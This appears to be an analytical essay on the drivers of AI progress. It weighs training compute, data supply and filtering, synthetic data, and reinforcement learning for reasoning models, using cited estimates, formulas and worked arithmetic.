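The nanochat run took about 3 hours on eight H100s and used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-2's compute is less certain because OpenAI didn't report how many passes the model made through its training text. Gundlach quotes an Epoch AI estimate in which 12 passes is the most credible figure and 20 is the average of the possibilities. The 6*ND* formula gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for 12 passes and 1.9 × 10²¹ for 20.

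| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Calculated with 12 passes | Calculated with 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| Higher utilisation | 2.5× | 3.5× | 2.1× |
| Fewer operations, from better methods and data | 40× | 27× | 44× |

The hardware figure compares peak speed per dollar. Google's 2019 chips offered 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, while an H100 offers about 1,000 trillion for $3 an hour. Byrnes's guesses are all close to the calculated values, and they fit best if OpenAI made nearly 20 passes through the text.

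GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this gain came from better data and from changes smaller than replacing the LSTM. Together they cut the number of operations by a factor of 27 to 44 over seven years, or about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. This suggests that progress at a small, fixed scale is slower than most estimates for frontier models.

We can't tell from the records whether the split between methods (5×) and data (8×) is right. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality text accounts for only 2× to 4×. Much of the remaining gain attributed to data may have come from training on more varied text instead of repeating the same pages many times.

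## Training data: amount, quality and manufacture

In September 2026, Patel and Han varied data and methods independently to separate the effects of improvements in each, and found that better data had contributed more to efficiency. Data may also be the first input to run short, because training sets have grown much faster than the amount of text on the web.

### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated the amount of text on the public web from three numbers. Google's index held about 250 billion pages, an average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Together, these give roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gave a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

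Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of this text was good enough for training after duplicates were removed, but that developers could increase the effective size of that portion up to fivefold by training on it several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year and the web by at most 10%, so Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to need the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

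The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That was wrong because researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The newer date could also prove too early for similar reasons, but it has held up so far. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, still found that frontier training runs could use all the public text before 2030.

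DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years, again in late 2028 or early 2029.

The date depends heavily on how developers split their compute between parameters and text. If all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP had gone into pretraining at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have needed about 56 trillion tokens. At 100 times that ratio, the highest that Patel and Han report for frontier models, it would have needed ten times as many, or 560 trillion, which is more than the central estimate of the stock.

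Developers could also train on private text, or on images, video and audio. Private posts and messages would bring the total stock of text to about 3,100 trillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold them. They would also delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Epoch AI later estimated that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, but it is unclear how much text a second of video can replace in training a language model.

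### What repeated text is worth

The cheapest remedy is to train on the same text again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on repeated and on fresh text, then worked out how much fresh text would have given each repeated run's loss. Let *U* be the number of different tokens, *D* the total number of tokens in training with repeats included, and *U*<sub>eq</sub> the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

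$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

If a model trained on four passes through 1 billion tokens is as good as one trained on 3.4 billion fresh tokens, its 3 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have. Each repeated token was therefore worth 0.8 of a fresh one on average.

In the experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Developers who train small models on a lot of text can therefore repeat it more often.

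Larger models benefit from fewer passes over the same text. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A model that is too large for its text, or is trained on it too many times, starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Chai and Xiong's fitted formula implies that, for a fixed amount of text, extra compute eventually makes the model worse however the developer uses it.

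That limit comes partly from the training recipe. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reproduced the problem with 200 million tokens of web text, on which a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. They then raised weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by shrinking the parameters slightly at each step, to up to 30 times its usual value. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. They estimate that with unlimited compute the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method. These models are tiny by frontier standards, but the result shows that developers can use more compute to make up for limited text.

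Even with ordinary methods and no repetition, a developer can improve a model by enlarging it while keeping the text fixed. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would still have the loss that comes from limited text. Matching that model by increasing text and parameters in balance would take about 7 times the text and 8 times the parameters, or 56 times the compute. Enlarging the model alone can therefore replace at most a 56-fold increase in balanced compute, which is two and a half years of growth at the fivefold annual rate of 2020 to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates about a hundredfold, with a stock of 300 trillion tokens.

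The effect of repeating data also depends on the type of model and the stage of training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated text sooner than standard ones. But *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when developers mix a small specialised dataset into plentiful general text, repeating the small dataset 15 to 20 times can be best. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in post-training on long worked examples of reasoning, repeating a few examples can work better than adding new ones.

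### Choosing better text

Raw web pages contain a lot of menus, adverts, spam and copied text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied standard filters to a random sample of Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open datasets, and recorded how much text survived:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
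| Repetition | Pages without many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a language detector scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Deduplication removes copies so that training doesn't accidentally use compute on the same page many times. A quality classifier is a small program that learns from examples to tell useful text from the rest. Developers can also have a language model grade the pages. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used such grades to choose 172 billion tokens for training Gemma 3 models. These models did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection.

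The mix of training data also affects performance. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) predicted models' test scores from their size and number of training tokens. Adding information about the models' design and the make-up of their data improved the predictions by 3% to 28%. Training data with 15% to 25% code gave the best balance between language and coding skills.

### Separating data from model design

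Patel and Han picked a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages like those used to train GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. They trained the recipes on the datasets in different combinations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and the newer recipe 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the total gain.

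Patel and Han found little sign that a better recipe needed better data to work, or the reverse. But the two gains overlap. Multiplying 12.0× by 3.7× gives 44×, whereas the recipe and data of 2025 together improved on those of 2019 by only about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. The exact ratio between the two gains is therefore less reliable than the finding that data mattered a great deal.

The tests also favoured some datasets. The Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the questions were mostly in ordinary English prose. Different datasets would have done better on a programming test. The experiment did not cover post-training, data written by experts or data produced by AI.

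Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had earlier proposed almost the same experiment and predicted that the datasets would matter more. Millidge argued that forecasters wrongly attribute to "algorithms" whatever progress compute can't explain. According to Millidge, Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same design and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, because developers replaced mostly uncurated web pages with text aimed at the skills they wanted. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who wandered in from the jungle and Qwen3 to one whose parents had drilled it for the exam since birth. But not all of this gain should count as progress, because drilling for an exam raises the score more than it raises general ability.

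In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho calls Millidge's case the best argument for data that he knows of, but he isn't sure the numbers support it. Some studies found very fast software progress even after trying to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs. Filtering human text, or selecting it in other ways, could explain part of this progress, as could improvements that grow with scale.

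Data may not matter as much at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra used about 100 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They warn that small models have little capacity and gain a lot from careful data selection, whereas large models can still learn something from poor text. An experiment at a small fixed scale also can't measure how much model research helped by making larger runs possible.

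Mohri and colleagues found direct evidence for the warning about filtering when they trained models of different sizes on a pool of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. At low compute, models did better on the filtered versions. With more compute, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered pool. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

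Filtering is still useful for now. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would beat the RefinedWeb selection only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousand times Astra's compute. Until then, a moderate filter is probably best. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reaches that conclusion directly, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that accepting slightly worse text beat repeating the top 1%. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, German models with up to 1 billion parameters learned more from repeating a small, information-dense selection than from seeing new, more varied pages. They may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from the extra variety.

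If the best filter gets looser as runs grow, part of the 12× gain from data will shrink at larger scales. Filtering can also yield only limited gains, because most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selections from the same Common Crawl. Developers who want further gains from data increasingly have to make new data.

### Making new data

The simplest way to do this is distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's outputs. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which gives the student more information per example. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That last figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation saves the most when someone else has already trained one.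 According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold this way, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did so illicitly with its models. Distillation also helps explain why prices fall so fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits it with most of the efficiency gains in running models.

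Synthetic data is training data that AI systems produce. Quantity is hardly a constraint, since OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is quality, because a model trained repeatedly on unfiltered AI output can drift towards uniform, unrealistic text. Mixing in human text reduces this problem.

Generating training data with a model works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass a check. Epoch AI estimates that for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tens of millions of tokens of human data led to trillions of tokens of generated data.

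The developer is using compute to get more data. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer keeps everything the model writes, each training token takes about a third more compute than one from the web. If only one attempt in ten passes the check, each training token takes more than four times as much compute as one from the web.

Developers can't fill the gap by paying people to write in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers therefore pay for smaller amounts of expert work that the web lacks. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models, so that its systems can learn the steps as well as the finished spreadsheet.

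They also pay for practice environments for reinforcement learning, simulated settings where a model can act and a program scores the result. One might be a working copy of a shopping website, another a large codebase with a missing feature. Reed (2026), a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes in the essay *The Goodhart Singularity* that each environment from the start-up Mechanize takes one engineer about a week and targets a single weakness seen in a frontier model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take around 200 years of engineering work, which large companies could easily afford. The supply of specialists is a tighter limit. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

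AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, compared with tens of billions on compute. Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. These figures leave out AI companies' own staff and the compute they use to generate data. Some people guess that this compute is about 20% of the companies' total, which would mean the largest developers each spend billions more.

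### Whether data will become the bottleneck

A shortage of web text has not visibly slowed frontier AI progress so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss on unseen code fell faster after February 2026 than before. The harder case is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and software improves much faster than anyone can collect new data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson concludes that data would slow progress in such a period but not stop it.

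Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to matter much then, because software progress also reduces the data needed for a given capability, and researchers can reuse the same text across experiments. Quality is a bigger concern. So far, developers have improved their data mainly by extracting what people already know, through filtering, expert demonstrations and copies of real software. Once AI systems surpass the best humans, they will have to create better examples from scratch.

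Davidson replies that this handicap would apply equally to every later step. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and worse data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress would still accelerate. This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If the multiplier instead grew by half at every step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, each improvement would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

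Newly invented methods create a similar problem. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. No such material would exist for a replacement that an AI system had just invented, so the next generation of models might be worse at using it. Davidson thinks AI systems could write this material themselves, though this would take some compute, and would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the length of the fast period. Davidson also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human AI researchers, since few records exist of how good researchers choose what to try.

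Forecasts of very fast software progress extrapolate from past efficiency gains, which may also be a poor guide. If Patel and Han are right, much of the past progress came from selecting text that people had already written. Davidson accepts that such forecasts could be too aggressive for this reason. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers would be well suited to testing datasets against each other, because they could run large numbers of these experiments.

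Reed raises the strongest objection, which concerns everything outside AI research. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. The web is full of advice about running a company or winning a board game, but has few step-by-step records of someone doing it. Simulations don't solve this, because whoever builds one must already know what success looks like. Even in programming, where automatic tests are unusually good, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. For a new product, the right answer depends on what customers want, which nobody knows until the product is on sale.

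Davidson's best answer is that a learning method can transfer to tasks where a learned skill can't. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced programs that mastered both. AI companies could develop a method that learns quickly on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then apply it to ordinary jobs with no more data than a human trainee needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience.

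The answer is persuasive for jobs where good work is visible in the recording, but weaker where the result takes years to appear, because even a fast learner has to wait for the outcome. Many companies would also refuse to share the recordings, as Davidson acknowledges. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that learning from little data is possible, yet self-driving cars have taken decades to develop because developers have to show that each round of improvements works safely on real roads.

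A shortage of data is more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. In mathematics and programming, developers can use compute to generate almost as much useful data as they want. In work that only people or markets can judge, the pace of progress will depend much more on how quickly AI systems get real-world experience and how long the results take.

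## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In mathematics and programming, developers turn compute into training data mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model to learn long reasoning in this way. Measured progress sped up at about the same time. Whether progress can stay fast depends partly on the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning further. Developers started with very little of it, so at first they could multiply it many times over for almost nothing.

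### How developers train a reasoning model

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of tasks with checkable answers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail. For each task, the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

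$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for the two successes and −0.58 for the six failures. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to be hard but possible for the current model. Developers begin with a pretrained model because one with random parameters would almost never succeed.

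Microsoft AI also subtracts a penalty for length, which is larger on problems that the model usually solves, so the model learns to be brief on easy problems but can still think for a long time about hard ones. The model had seen no examples of written-out reasoning before this stage, yet it kept improving over thousands of training steps and eventually scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

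Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the models had almost never chosen, but it strengthened some wrong moves too.

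The share of puzzles solved at the first attempt rose steadily. But for the larger models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, so most of the gain was in reliability. This may not hold everywhere. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), both measures rose on the tasks Meta used for training.

### Why longer thinking helps

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it can do more work on a hard problem only by producing more tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as one that answers in a single token. The text also serves as notes, which the model can use to build on an intermediate result, find a mistake or try another approach.

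Performance often rises steadily with the logarithm of inference compute. In OpenAI's launch chart for o1, using 100 times as much compute raised the model's score on an AIME test from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* finds similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on another reasoning benchmark, though on some tests the gains are smaller or stop below 80%. Someone has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers a question.

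Developers can also run several agents on a problem at once, which adds compute without making the user wait much longer. Meta's version scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

Newer models need less thinking to reach a given result. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

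### The acceleration of 2024

The ECI has risen faster since September 2024, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether this acceleration also appeared in other measures. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models' results.

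Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit best, starting higher than the line for other models and rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the test doesn't show whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating. As of November 2026, Epoch AI still described the ECI's rise since September 2024 as linear, which favours a single change.

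WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for those conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, and they are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so benchmarks probably exaggerate how much AI progress has sped up across all kinds of work.

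The gains extend beyond those two subjects. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training, on a wider range of benchmarks. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning seemed to help little with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Even these benchmarks were mostly closed questions with clear answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much faster AI has improved at open-ended work.

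### Compute, method and data together

The same Epoch AI analysis estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have been needed to match the gains from reasoning. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, the science exam. Estimates for other models and benchmarks were mostly between 1× and 100×, with a central value near 10×. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

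Reasoning was therefore a tenfold improvement in software by the usual definition, which counts only training compute. The reasoning models also used far more compute to answer each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off, and switching it on multiplied that number by another 10 to 20.

Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. Ord concluded from the same data that longer thinking accounted for most of the gain. They disagree because Epoch AI credited training with all of the improvement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed without extended thinking, including any that came from its longer answers. Ord compared the new model with the older one at the same number of tokens and found only a small difference. Ord's comparison better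 isolates the effect of training, but it leaves out part of what training achieved, since the older model had not learned to use so many tokens well.

Data is just as hard to separate, because developers use compute to produce the attempts that a model learns from. They can also get more from the same compute by writing better tasks. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks account for a large part of recent efficiency gains in reinforcement learning. Those gains could reasonably count as data, because they come from new tasks, or as better methods, because they reduce the compute needed.

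Older estimates of post-training gains are also large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists rough calculations that Davidson and colleagues made in 2023, before reasoning models. They found that a single technique usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Multiplying these figures together would overstate the total gain, because techniques can overlap and may help on different tasks. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3× a year, without explaining how it got that number.

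### Returns to reinforcement learning compute

The largest public study of these returns comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of unseen problems that the models solved. With *C* for reinforcement learning compute, they described the results with

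$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling the model approaches as compute grows, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with *B* equal to 1 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> equal to 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 33% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 10,000 and 57% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase, to a million GPU-hours, adds only about 2 points, bringing the success rate to just under 60%.

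Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and closely predicted the second half. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. Changes to the training set-up can raise the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

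Most developers don't train for long enough to see the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses a simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The formula predicted mathematics results reliably for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but was less accurate for coding and planning. Microsoft AI and Meta also report steady gains of this kind. Meta's charts show compute only in training steps, which outsiders can't convert into operations or money.

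Pretraining affects these returns too. In chess and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, Shen and colleagues found that models improved faster under reinforcement learning if they had trained on more text beforehand. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Frontier developers can't copy those percentages, but the result suggests that they benefit from increasing compute for both stages.

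### Ord's argument about cost

Ord argued in October 2025 that developers had little room left to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. The argument depends partly on how much additional reinforcement learning improves performance. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope for longer thinking. A rise from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 has a similar slope.

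Ord then used older estimates that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. If so, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about the increase between successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Poor returns are plausible because pretraining provides a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single score.

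Poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If pretraining uses one unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses *r*, the total is 1 + *r*. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies that total by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*):

| Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
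|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2× |

Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody could afford. A further tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning, but Ord called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

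Costs may rise even faster than the table implies. Reinforcement learning uses less of a chip's capacity than pretraining does, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation, about half what it assumes for pretraining, so each operation costs roughly twice as much.

The arithmetic in the table is hard to dispute, but the estimate of returns is much weaker. Epoch AI objected that Ord's slopes came from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's later version includes a labelled copy of the o1 chart that confirms the hundredfold range, but the slopes still come from one company's early models on one kind of test.

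Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. If the slope doubled, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times. Comparing reinforcement learning with longer thinking also stops making sense on harder tasks, because it has enabled models to do tasks, including many in METR's suite, that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of thinking.

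### How much compute post-training uses

Outsiders cannot say with confidence where each developer now stands in that table. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to fit a growth trend. The available figures for reinforcement learning compute range from almost nothing to more than was used for all of pretraining.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, and less than 1% as much for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Both models had first learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they needed less reinforcement learning. By contrast, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For the coding company Cursor's Composer 1.5, reinforcement learning used more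 compute than pretraining, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

Estimates of reinforcement learning compute differ widely even for DeepSeek, one of the more open developers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, for the closely related R1-Zero. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only about 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that time. The 20% estimate is too high unless R1 needed much more chip time than R1-Zero or its training mostly used a faster number format.

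### Ord's argument and the progress of 2026

Progress didn't slow in the year after Ord's essay. If growth in the ECI frontier had fallen back after GPT-5 to 6 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 158 by November 2026, instead of 174.

This is strong evidence against Ord's broader suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because pretraining also changed. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* supports this for OpenAI's recent past. It reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI then solved its pretraining problems, which fits the faster fall in its pretraining loss in 2026.

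A better base model could also have made reinforcement learning more productive, as it did in experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Khatri and colleagues. Ord's slopes come from a period when OpenAI was probably reusing the same base model, so they may understate how much reinforcement learning can improve a stronger one.

The published compute estimates fit Ord's view of costs. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, a model with the same pretraining and ten times as much reinforcement learning would need 2.75 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is nearly three times the estimate for Astra, the largest known run. Other developers may have started with less reinforcement learning than xAI and still had room for a tenfold increase that added little to their total compute, but no model is publicly known to have used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 4.

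Reinforcement learning compute probably can't return to its early growth rate. It grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Once it matches pretraining compute, another tenfold increase would take just over a year, even if total training compute grows fivefold annually and all the growth goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI predicted such a slowdown in May 2025, five months before Ord's essay. By Ord's exchange rate, a fivefold increase in reinforcement learning compute has about the same effect as 2.2 times as much thinking. A year of growth at the pace between o1 and o3 would have about the same effect as 32 times as much. For faster gains than fivefold annual growth allows, developers will need better tasks, more efficient training methods or stronger pretrained models.

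## Dividing the credit between compute, algorithms and data

If growth in compute slows, the effect on AI progress depends partly on how much compute has contributed so far. Researchers usually estimate this with growth accounting, which economists developed to divide a country's economic growth between capital, labour and a remainder they call productivity. In AI, the remainder is software progress.

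### Growth accounting

Effective compute is a product, so taking logarithms turns its growth into a sum. If training compute grows by a factor of *g*<sub>C</sub> a year and software efficiency by a factor of *g*<sub>A</sub>, the growth factor of effective compute, *g*<sub>E</sub>, satisfies

$$\ln g_E = \ln g_C + \ln g_A, \qquad \text{compute's share} = \frac{\ln g_C}{\ln g_C + \ln g_A}$$

The table combines growth in frontier training compute, which was 5× a year from 2020 to early 2025, with two estimates of software progress, 3× and 10× a year. It assigns two-thirds of software's share to data and one-third to methods, roughly the split Patel and Han found.

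| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Data's share | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 39% | 20% |

Compute contributes more than data and methods together under the lower estimate, but about as much as data alone under the higher one. The range in Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, 2× to 50× a year, implies a compute share of 70% at the low end and 29% at the high end. The split between data and methods is even less certain, because it comes from small models without post-training.

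Compute's share also depends on the period chosen. Between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest publicly known training run grew only about 1.7-fold a year. Compute's share for those fourteen months would be 33% if software progress were 3× a year and 19% if it were 10×.

### A regression on 809 models

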